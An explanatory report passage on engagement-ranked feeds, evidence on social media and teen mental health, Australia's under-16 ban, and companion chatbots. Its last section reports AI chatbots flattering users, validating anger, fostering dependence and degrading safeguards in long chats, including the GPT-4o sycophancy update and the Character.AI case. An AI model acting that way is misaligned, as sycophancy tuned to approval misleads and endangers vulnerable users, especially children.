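The platform can observe the middle column but not the last one, so it sees engagement double and then the user quit without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement peaks at the point where the benefit reaches zero. If the platform had instead raised the span to 0.95 and left moreishness at zero, she would also have watched 20 items, but her benefit would have been 20.

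The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it infers what they want from what they do. Maximising engagement still comes close to maximising benefit when no item is very moreish and all are about equally valuable. One way to tell whether a platform meets these conditions is to ask users how they feel after short and long sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish.

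The model is theoretical and isn't based on measurements of real users. It assumes that a user's system 2 correctly predicts how long system 1 will keep her on the app, and that she stays away when a visit isn't worth it, so her expected benefit never drops below zero. This looks optimistic for children. A 13-year-old may misjudge how long she will stay, or may keep opening the app because her friends make their weekend plans on it. Her benefit could then fall well below zero with no drop in engagement to alert anyone.

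### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Milli and colleagues tested whether people want the tweets that a ranking based on engagement selects for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 adult Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

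The tweets that the algorithm picked expressed more anger than those in a chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much tweets normally vary). The political tweets it picked were also more hostile to the other side, by 0.24. People said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Over all tweets, however, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06, which suggests that engagement ranking does not simply override what people want.

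The researchers then re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by what the person had said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but mainly because there were fewer tweets from political opponents. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same.

A newer study of 715 American X users suggests a reason for the gap. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared users' own values, such as caring or tradition, with the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts they followed matched their values moderately well (an average correlation of 0.30), but what the algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, probably because people reply to argue. X weights replies heavily, and Epstein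 and colleagues suggest a loop in which arguing with a post brings more posts of the same kind. They have not yet tested this causally, and their data on individual behaviour include only 961 actions by 149 people.

Neither study provides direct evidence about children, and politics is probably a small part of what most 13-year-olds watch. But both show that ranking by engagement can depart from what users say they want, at least on some subjects. We don't know whether the gap is bigger for teenagers, though children's weaker self-control is a reason to expect that it is.

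### How a feed narrows towards distressing material

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (November 2026) describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. When the content concerns weight loss or body image, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", according to the Commission's longer statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). TikTok rejects these preliminary findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

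A feed could fill with sad videos without anyone intending it. Suppose 5 in every 100 videos in a boy's feed are sad. He finishes 80% of the sad ones and 40% of the others, and the software fills each new batch in proportion to what he finished in the last. The ratio of sad videos to others then doubles with every batch, so the sad share rises from 5% to 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and, after five rounds, 63%. This happens even though his tastes and the rates at which he finishes each kind of video stay the same, and he may be finishing the sad ones because they worry him.

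Unlike in this example, many real feeds have rules that force some variety, and users can press "not interested", which had a high weight in Twitter's 2023 formula. But few people use such buttons. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

Some unhappy teenagers look for sad videos and would find them without a feed, which makes it harder to tell how much the feed is responsible for what they watch. A similar question arose about political extremism on YouTube, which many people blamed on the site's recommendations. Milli and colleagues note that later research found viewers often reached extreme channels through outside links and their own subscriptions.

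### Accounts that pose as teenagers

Researchers can isolate what the feed contributes by using test accounts instead of real children. They register an account with a teenager's age, follow a script (such as lingering on every sad video) and log what the feed shows. Amnesty International did this on TikTok in 2023. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) reports that Amnesty's accounts received a disproportionate amount of distressing material after showing an interest in mental health, and that their feeds quickly turned into loops of videos that romanticised self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

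Such a result is good evidence that the feed can do this, and that any protections for young users failed to prevent it that time. The evidence is strongest when a second account of the same age follows a different script and gets a different feed, because then only the accounts' behaviour can explain the difference.

The time an account takes to reach harmful videos depends heavily on the script that controls its viewing. In the arithmetic above, sad videos took five rounds to become the majority, but they would take only two if the account finished every sad video and a tenth of the others. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) scripted viewing on YouTube with a program that waited three seconds on a short video. The researchers think YouTube's software counted this as a skip, and the recommendations became erratic. When the program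 behaved like somebody who would watch anything, YouTube began showing it an advertisement as every fifth video. Scripts like these don't capture how real children watch, because children get bored, laugh at things and stop for dinner.

A test account cannot show how many children behave like its script, or what share of real teenagers' feeds is harmful. It also cannot show that the videos hurt anyone, since nobody was watching. Bekavac and Mayer add that outside audits can show how a system behaves but not why. Records of what real children saw would provide more evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request such non-public data from very large platforms to assess the risks they pose, including risks to minors.

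### Ranking on something other than engagement

The simplest alternative is to show the newest posts first, but this is expensive for the platform because people use it less. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. The feed wasn't clearly safer, either, because the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal ranking had been demoting some of those posts. A child with a chronological feed would probably spend less time on it but might see worse content.

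Quality ratings cost much less. A platform can pay people to rate items, or train software to imitate the raters, and then add the rating to the score it uses to rank items. YouTube did something like this when it demoted "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after one month but less active after two years. Launch tests usually last a week or two, so a company that relied on them could reject a change that would have increased use within a few months.

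Platforms can also ask users directly, and five of the seven at the workshop were already using answers to questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Few people answer, so software has to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and real answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. The wording matters too, because most posts meet a standard as low as "worth your time."

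Even a perfect prediction won't change what comes first if its weight is too small. Suppose the 13-year-old would call the football clip worth her time with probability 0.6, the influencers' row 0.3 and the crash diet 0.2, and the feed adds this probability as a fourth term alongside the weights that favour watching. With a weight of 2, the crash diet still comes first, scoring 3.74 to the football clip's 3.30. The football clip overtakes it only once the weight exceeds 3.1. A company could therefore truthfully say that it uses survey answers in ranking, even if they don't change what she sees first.

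Trials of survey-based ranking have gone well by the platforms' own measures. In 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that satisfaction and viewing time both rose in a week-long trial on 5.1% of a short-video platform's main traffic. In *MTRec* (2025), engineers built a model of satisfaction because clicks are a poor measure of it, but they judged their live test by viewing time. The increase of about 7% is weak evidence that users were more satisfied. Companies also have little reason to publish trials in which satisfaction rose and viewing fell, so the published record may overstate how often the two rise together.

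*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent trial, changed what 9,386 American adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. It used a browser extension, so it did not need the platforms' cooperation. Participants got either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted constructive posts or one that added reliable news. On average across the five alternatives, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, but participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the alternatives mostly targeted political division, so the trial is a poor test of how much a gentler ranking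 could help a teenager on a phone.

Replacing one weight with another may also achieve less than the three-video example implies. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation and found that changing the weights barely reduced the advantage of posts from unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. Because the ranking score is a sum, enough predicted likes can always make up for a lack of anything else. A threshold that held a post back unless the model also predicted thoughtful responses did reduce the advantage, without reducing engagement in the simulation. None of these studies tested such a threshold on children, but a children's feed could have a similar rule, so that videos children tend to regret watching would not be promoted however much viewing the model predicted.

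Most platforms at the workshop valued surveys and quality ratings at least partly because they might keep users coming back for longer. That is still engagement, measured over months instead of minutes, and a child can return to an app every day for a year without being better off. In experiments, general well-being usually changes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. One platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that raising their general well-being was much harder. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, such as the effect of diet videos on somebody with an eating disorder. YouTube researchers have worked on this by changing recommendations to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of lowering the average across all users.

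## What the evidence shows about feeds and children's health

Researchers have good evidence that teenagers who use social media heavily are in worse health than others, disputed evidence that their use is the cause, and very little evidence on whether particular design features, such as a feed ranked by engagement, cause harm. People who argue about social media and children often don't distinguish between these three claims. Most studies measure total hours on social media, including time spent chatting with friends, so they are only indirect evidence about feeds.

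### Heavy users and depression

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of the view that the harm is large and causal. In *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) say they are arguing one side of the case. They rely partly on a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, in which those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Among girls the ratio was 2.65, close to the ratio for sleeping less than seven hours a night (2.45) and far above the one for poverty (1.22).

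Researchers who consider the link weak tend to cite correlations. Jeff Hancock and colleagues combined 226 studies in 2022 and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall wellbeing, which is close to zero. Haidt and Rausch object that this measure combines depression and anxiety with much else, including social wellbeing. In the same analysis, the correlation was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety.

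A correlation of 0.13 and a doubled risk can describe the same teenagers. Suppose use and depressive symptoms both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.13, and the tenth of teenagers with the worst symptoms count as depressed. Use then accounts for less than 2% of the variation in symptoms, but about 13% of the heaviest fifth of users are depressed, compared with 7% of the lightest fifth. This ratio leaves out the middle three-fifths of users, whom the correlation includes.

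Other parts of a teenager's life are more strongly linked to life satisfaction than social media use is. Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026*, a digest of that year's report, reports that across 47 countries, going from a low to a high sense of belonging at school was associated with a gain in life satisfaction six times as large as the gain associated with going from heavy to light social media use.

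None of these figures shows the direction of causation. Nor does a new survey of 365 Australians aged 10 to 15, in which those who had started on social media younger reported more anxiety and depression, according to Therapy Toronto's *Starting social media younger linked to anxiety, depression in teens*. The headline of the university's own news article, Gilbert's *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (2026), goes further than a single survey can support. Families that let a seven-year-old use Instagram probably differ from other families in many ways, and those differences could also affect children's mental health.

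### Which comes first

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that when studies find a link over time, it suggests that "young people who already have mental-health problems" use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support this. They point to a cohort of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. They also cite a second large American cohort in which increases in use came before increases in depression, but earlier symptoms did not predict later use. They accept that other studies have found influence in both directions.

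Following the same children over time makes it less likely that prior illness explains a link between phone use and depression. It can't rule out something that changes during the study, such as bullying at school, which might lead a girl to use her phone more in the autumn and make her depressed by spring.

### Experiments in giving it up

Random assignment deals with prior illness because it makes depressed people about equally likely to end up in either group. Researchers have run dozens of trials in which some participants quit or cut down on social media and the rest carry on as usual. The table uses figures from Haidt and Rausch and gives effects in standard deviations. A positive number means that those who quit or cut down ended up better off.

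| Analysis | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson, 27 studies | All outcomes | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Ferguson's data, under one week | All outcomes | −0.18 |
| Ferguson's data, over one week | All outcomes | 0.16 |
| Later analysis, 32 trials, 5,544 people | Depression | 0.19 |
| Later analysis, 32 trials, 5,544 people | Anxiety | 0.28 |
| Later analysis, 32 trials, 5,544 people | Wellbeing | 0.22 |

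The psychologist Chris Ferguson concluded that his result undermined the causal claim, since the range of plausible values includes zero. Haidt and Rausch answer that he combined longer breaks with breaks of a day or two, when people may feel something like withdrawal, and that several of the studies he included did not reduce social media use at all. Researchers who divide up trials after seeing the overall result can find a division that suits their argument, but withdrawal is a plausible reason for this one, and the larger analysis is consistent with it. A break of a week or more probably makes the average participant feel slightly better.

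Those participants were typically adults, as Felton (2026) observes in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*. One trial that Haidt and Rausch single out enrolled 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25 and assigned half of them to cut their social media use to an hour a day for three weeks. This group became less depressed and anxious and slept better than the others, but a 12-year-old might respond differently. Participants also know that they are cutting back, so some of the improvement may come from expecting to feel better.

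Haidt and Rausch argue that even an effect of 0.22 standard deviations matters. They use a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. About 7.7% of people score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, that share would fall to about 5%, which would cut cases by about a third. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that everyone gains equally, that the gain lasts, and that results from mostly adult volunteers apply to teenagers.

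### Meta's internal research

Meta ran its own trial, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the trial using documents that US school districts obtained by suing the company. People who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. According to the filing, Meta called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company, while an employee insisted privately that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* reports that Meta says the method was flawed.

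Meta's complaint about the media narrative is fair. It is a version of the expectation problem, which applies just as much to trials run by outsiders. But Meta could have tested for this by giving some users a gentler feed without telling them, which no outside researcher could easily do. Project Mercury is modest evidence about children, because the summary in the filing gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and the study concerns a week away from Facebook.

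Haidt and Rausch also cite Meta's internal surveys. In one, a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their body image problems worse, and 22% said it improved their body image. In another, of 50,590 users in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. The results reflect the girls' own judgments about cause, and lawyers and whistleblowers chose which documents the public would see. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what Meta had reason to investigate than of how much harm Instagram did.

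### What one person's break leaves out

Felton argues that small effects in these trials are compatible with social media having a large effect on a generation. The trials test what happens when people quit for a few weeks after years of use, when they may already have formed a habit of comparing themselves with others. Haidt's claim is about what joining does over years. The trials also change one person's behaviour but not her friends' behaviour.

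Let Y be a girl's depression score. A trial of individuals estimates

Y(only she quits) − Y(nobody quits),

averaged over the participants. Haidt's claim is about something closer to

Y(everyone quits) − Y(nobody quits).

A girl who quits social media alone still sees the posts her friends show her at lunch, and she may miss the messages in which they arrange to meet. Neither would happen if everyone at her school quit. In an earlier study of US college students led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, which Haidt and Rausch describe, participants wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked what they would want if most of their campus gave up the apps too, the average fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have paid for this to happen.

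Felton concludes only that the trials can't show the effect is small, not that it is large. Evidence from whole populations could help. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, all of which found that mental health got worse where high-speed internet arrived, especially among young people and women. These studies avoid the problem of testing people who quit alone, but they can't easily separate the effect of feeds from that of the games, pornography and constant news that broadband also brought. The one contrary study they found, of the US between 2000 and 2008, linked broadband to fewer suicides, which the study attributes mainly to a better local economy.

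Some international comparisons do not fit Haidt's account. *Executive summary*, the overview of the World Happiness Report (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), notes that young people have become much less happy in North America and Western Europe. In the rest of the world, their happiness has not declined relative to adults', though social media is equally common there. If social media caused much of the Western decline, something else must have protected young people elsewhere or made those in the West more vulnerable.

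### Why researchers still disagree

Part of the explanation is that they read different studies. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports drew on similar types of research but shared less than 1% of their sources. Andrew Przybylski and Amy Orben, psychologists based in Britain, have long held that the associations are too small to support the conclusions people draw from them. Felton cites their 2019 analysis for that view.

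The sides also disagree about how much proof is enough. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide which answer is more likely, as a civil jury would, because they think a mistaken restriction would do little harm. Children would wait until 16 and talk to one another in other ways. Haidt and Rausch also include bullying and sextortion (blackmail over sexual images) in their case. They know of no researcher who denies that these happen to millions of adolescents, but these harms come mostly from misuse and would not show that a feed does harm when it works as designed.

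Some teenagers lose more than others by waiting until 16 to use social media. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by Haidt and Rausch, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel accepted or supported through hard times. A gay teenager in a small town, or a disabled one who rarely gets out, may have no comparable support nearby. A review of 90 studies from 26 countries, described in The Educator's *Research challenges narrative behind under-16 social media ban*, found that adolescents' online spaces are part of how they learn, connect and understand who they are. The review focuses on how young people describe their own experiences, so it is better at identifying benefits than at measuring them.

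Averages hide both these benefits and the worst harms. An average loss of 0.09 standard deviations could mean that every teenager is very slightly worse off, or that one in twenty loses 1.8 standard deviations, enough to take an average teenager below about 96% of her peers, while the rest are unaffected. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, whose view is closer to the second. She says that a small number of people cannot stop despite serious impairment, and that "addiction" is the wrong word for the vast majority. A trial could distinguish these possibilities by reporting how many participants got much better or much worse, but it would need many more participants than one that reports only an average.

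### Australia's ban for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Unlike the trials, the law also applies to a child's friends. The official evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the law took effect and again about three months later.

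| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent did not know the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

After Australia's age ban took effect, children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing did not change. Use fell only slightly, mainly because platforms did not ask many children to confirm their age; half of those who still had accounts said they had never been asked. Some activity also moved to messaging services. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* reports that the share of children using these services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%.

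Other surveys also found that most teenagers stayed on the platforms. BMJ Group reported in June 2026 that, among 408 Australians aged 12 to 17, more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 but rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, so the law may have held back an increase. The sample was small and mostly from one state, so this is only weak evidence. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the ban after four months and only about 5% two months later. Teenagers said they would leave only if two in three of their peers left first.

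Haidt and two colleagues have instead emphasised that platforms removed 4.7 million accounts belonging to an estimated 2.5 million children, according to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*. That figure counts closed accounts, so a child who lost three accounts and opened a new one adds three to it but is still an account holder in the eSafety survey.

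The unchanged wellbeing scores are almost no evidence about whether social media does harm. Suppose ten children in every hundred had lost their accounts because of the law, and the wellbeing of each of those ten had risen by 0.2 standard deviations. The average for all hundred would then rise by 0.02. The changes in average scores that the eSafety Commissioner counted as statistically significant ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, so a survey of that size would very probably not have detected a rise of 0.02. The evaluation also has no comparison group of children who were not subject to the law, and the surveys took place at different times of year. Children reported doing more homework in the second survey, perhaps because the first ran into the summer holidays.

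Surveys that ask people what the ban did give inconsistent results. In the eSafety survey, 65.4% of children said it had made no difference to them, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. One child aged 13 to 15 wrote, "I feel more isolated and distant from everyone in my life". But when the Family Online Safety Institute (2026) surveyed about 2,000 children and parents in each of two waves, a majority reported benefits for children's mental health, though half of the children had kept at least some accounts. Parents and children who support a law may credit it with changes that would have happened anyway. The eSafety Commissioner's questionnaires about distress and sleep are the safer guide because respondents do not have to judge what the law caused. The Commissioner collected six-month data in June and July 2026 and scheduled the twelve-month survey for November and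 December.

### From use to design

Even if social media makes teenagers depressed, the feed might not be the cause. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, and in one population study that Haidt and Rausch cite, symptoms of mental illness rose soon after it arrived on a campus. But Facebook introduced its news feed only in September 2006 and the like button in 2009. If Facebook did harm these students, the cause was probably something more basic, such as seeing everyone else's photographs.

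Direct tests of design have mostly produced small results. Hiding like counts on Instagram did not improve general wellbeing, and neither did the six-month trial of alternative rankings for American adults. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, still thinks that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations have been very important in producing problematic use. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics is less sure which features do the most harm. She expects that "the evidence for each design feature will be weaker" when researchers test them one at a time, because the features affect children in combination. Both spoke to the Associated Press for Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

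Testing a feed's features one at a time could hide their combined effect. Suppose a boy would lose 30 minutes of sleep to autoplay alone, 30 to infinite scroll alone, and 35 to the two together, since either is enough to keep him watching. A company that switches off only autoplay finds that he sleeps five minutes longer. It gets the same result when it switches off only infinite scroll, and concludes that neither matters much, although switching off both would give him back 35 minutes.

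Other features do harm only in combination. He might lose sleep only if a midnight notification woke him and a compelling feed then kept him up. Removing either one would then restore all the lost sleep, so a test that removed just one would produce strong evidence. Livingstone's prediction therefore holds best for features that can stand in for each other. The prediction also makes the claim of harm harder to refute, because harmless features would produce weak results too. Researchers can tell the difference only by changing several features at once and including groups with each feature alone.

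The effects of a feed's design are hard to separate from the effects of its content, because ranking affects a child mainly by changing what she sees. A diet video may hurt her in any feed. A useful comparison keeps the available videos and her friends the same and changes only how the software selects and presents what she sees. If she does better with the new design, the old one contributed to the harm, even though the videos were the immediate cause.

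A feed's design can also harm children through an illness they already have. A depressed boy finishes more sad videos, and a feed that counts viewing as interest gives him more of them. Livingstone says there is ample evidence that vulnerable children are more susceptible to the platforms' design features. So the feed may have harmed the boy even if he was depressed before he opened the app. Finding out whether a different feed would have left him less ill requires comparing depressed teenagers who got different feeds.

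In Smithsonian magazine's *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution*, Odgers says we should ask how to design social media to be safe and supportive. This advice does not depend on who is right about average effects.

### A trial that would settle most of it

Felton's ideal experiment would take whole schools of children who have never used social media and encourage some of the schools to stay off it. That would test joining, over years, with friends included. To learn about design as well, researchers could assign schools at random to three groups:

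- Children join the usual apps when they and their parents choose.
- Children join the same apps at the same point, with the same posts available, but without engagement ranking, autoplay, infinite scroll or night-time notifications.
- Families agree together to keep their children off until 16.

Comparing children who use the usual apps with children who stay off social media would estimate the effect of social media as a whole. Comparing the usual apps with the altered ones would estimate the effect of the design, and comparing the altered apps with staying off would show any effect that remained without those features. The children would have to be about ten at the start, because most American and British adolescents join before 13. Researchers would measure the children's mental health before any of them joined, so that they could report results separately for those who were already unwell.

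To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, such a trial would need about 1,570 people in each group if it randomised individuals. Randomising schools would take more people, because pupils at the same school resemble one another. With 100 children per school and 2% of the variation lying between schools, each group would need about 4,700 children in 47 schools, or about 14,000 children across three groups. If half the families ignored their assignment, the measured difference could halve, and the trial would then need four times as many schools.

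Australia's experience suggests that many families would ignore it. The group with altered apps avoids much of this problem, because its members could stay on the same apps as their friends. But only the platforms could easily supply the altered versions. Platforms already assign users to different versions of a feed at random. For this trial, they would have to assign whole schools, keep the versions running for several years and let outsiders measure the children's health.

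## How companion chatbots build dependence

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that a company builds as a friend, partner or confidant, or that a user treats as one. Character.AI designed its app for this purpose, and users talk to invented characters on it. ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool, but some teenagers confide in it too. A chatbot writes a new reply to whatever a child types and may remember what she told it last month, whereas a feed can only choose among videos that other people have made.

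*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) brings together several surveys of chatbot use. About two-thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, and three in ten use them daily. ChatGPT is the most popular, at 59%, followed by Google's Gemini at 23%. In a British survey, 64% of children aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, mostly for schoolwork and information. But 35% said chatting with one felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among children with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help. A Common Sense Media survey found that most American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly.

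None of these figures measures dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so heavily that the user finds it hard to stop or loses contact with other people. A child can say that a chatbot feels like a friend because it writes in a friendly way, without depending on it.

### From approval to attachment

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines reward signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Users' approval, like viewing time, is a proxy for their benefit, and it can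 be high even when they don't benefit.

Suppose a girl tells a companion chatbot that her friends ignored her at lunch and she is finished with them. One reply sympathises, asks what happened and suggests messaging the friend she trusts most. Another agrees that her friends don't deserve her. To use invented numbers, the first reply scores 0.70 for quality and has a 0.60 chance of a thumbs-up, while the second scores 0.55 and has a 0.85 chance. If the total score is quality plus w times the chance of a thumbs-up, the second reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.6. Training then makes replies like the second more likely for everybody, including children whose friends were just busy.

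Product teams build features around the model that keep a child talking to it. Memory lets a chatbot ask on Thursday about a quarrel the child mentioned on Monday. A persona gives it a name, a manner and sometimes a romantic role. A question at the end of a reply, or a notification the next day, invites the child to continue. Each feature has an ordinary justification, and memory is convenient. Together they produce a chatbot that is always available and nearly always takes the child's side, so a lonely child gets the kind of answer the system was built to give.

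Neugnot-Cerioli argues that a chatbot's agreeableness matters more in adolescence because teenagers learn how to get along with people partly through disagreement and rejection, which contradict their expectations and lead them to adjust. An agreeable chatbot gives them fewer occasions to do so. The argument draws on research about teenagers and other people, and on consultations with experts. No one has yet studied how years of chatbot use affect teenagers, because the products are too new.

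There is more direct evidence about adults. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair it (also cited in Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, *Affective AI Safety*, 2026). They also rated those replies more highly, so a company that chose between chatbots by asking them which they preferred would have picked the one that made reconciliation less likely.

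### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has documented a case in which users' approval probably made a chatbot more sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

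Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

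This is OpenAI's account of its own error, and it does not isolate the effect of the ratings because the company changed several things at once. OpenAI says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Its admission that it overruled its own testers when it decided to launch is more convincing, since it had little to gain from revealing this.

Whether the model malfunctioned depends on whether it is judged by OpenAI's written rules or by the rewards used in training. The update broke the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. But the model was trained on a weighted set of reward signals, and it was good at earning those rewards.

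OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. In August 2025 it reported that its next major model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to draw them out, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Many users complained that they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to subscribers. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may therefore lose some of the approval it trains for, even if users are better off.

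### When every reply looks acceptable

Most safety checks test whether a particular reply is dangerous. Suppose a boy asks a chatbot at midnight whether they can talk, and it answers kindly. Nobody would want it to refuse. If he does this every night for three months, he will lose a lot of sleep and may stop talking to his brother, but a moderator who read the whole log might not find one reply to remove. Ifländer and colleagues argue that this kind of harm builds up over many replies, and that tests of single replies cannot detect it.

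Heavy use also gives rare errors more chances to occur. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, someone who gets ten replies a week will see an unsafe one about every two years, while someone who gets 325 a day will see one about every three days.

A chatbot's error rate may rise as a conversation gets longer. In *Helping people when they need it most*, an August 2025 blog post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. It published the post the day the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), cites OpenAI's own figures for how GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions. The model scored 100% on single prompts and 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The second test may also have been harder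 in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of chat logs from people who had suffered bad outcomes, in which chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of messages. The analysis did not compare these people with users of the same chatbots who came to no harm, so it can't show how much the sycophancy contributed to the outcomes.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

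Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he became dependent on the app and had sexualised conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. According to her complaint, the chatbot urged him to come home to it in their last exchange.

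If the allegations are true, some of this behaviour was intended. Users came to Character.AI for characters with consistent personalities, and a character that professes love and stays in role is what the company promised. The character's last message may have fit the story and still been disastrous for the boy reading it. The sexual conversations look more like a failed safeguard, because the company's rules prohibited explicit sexual content.

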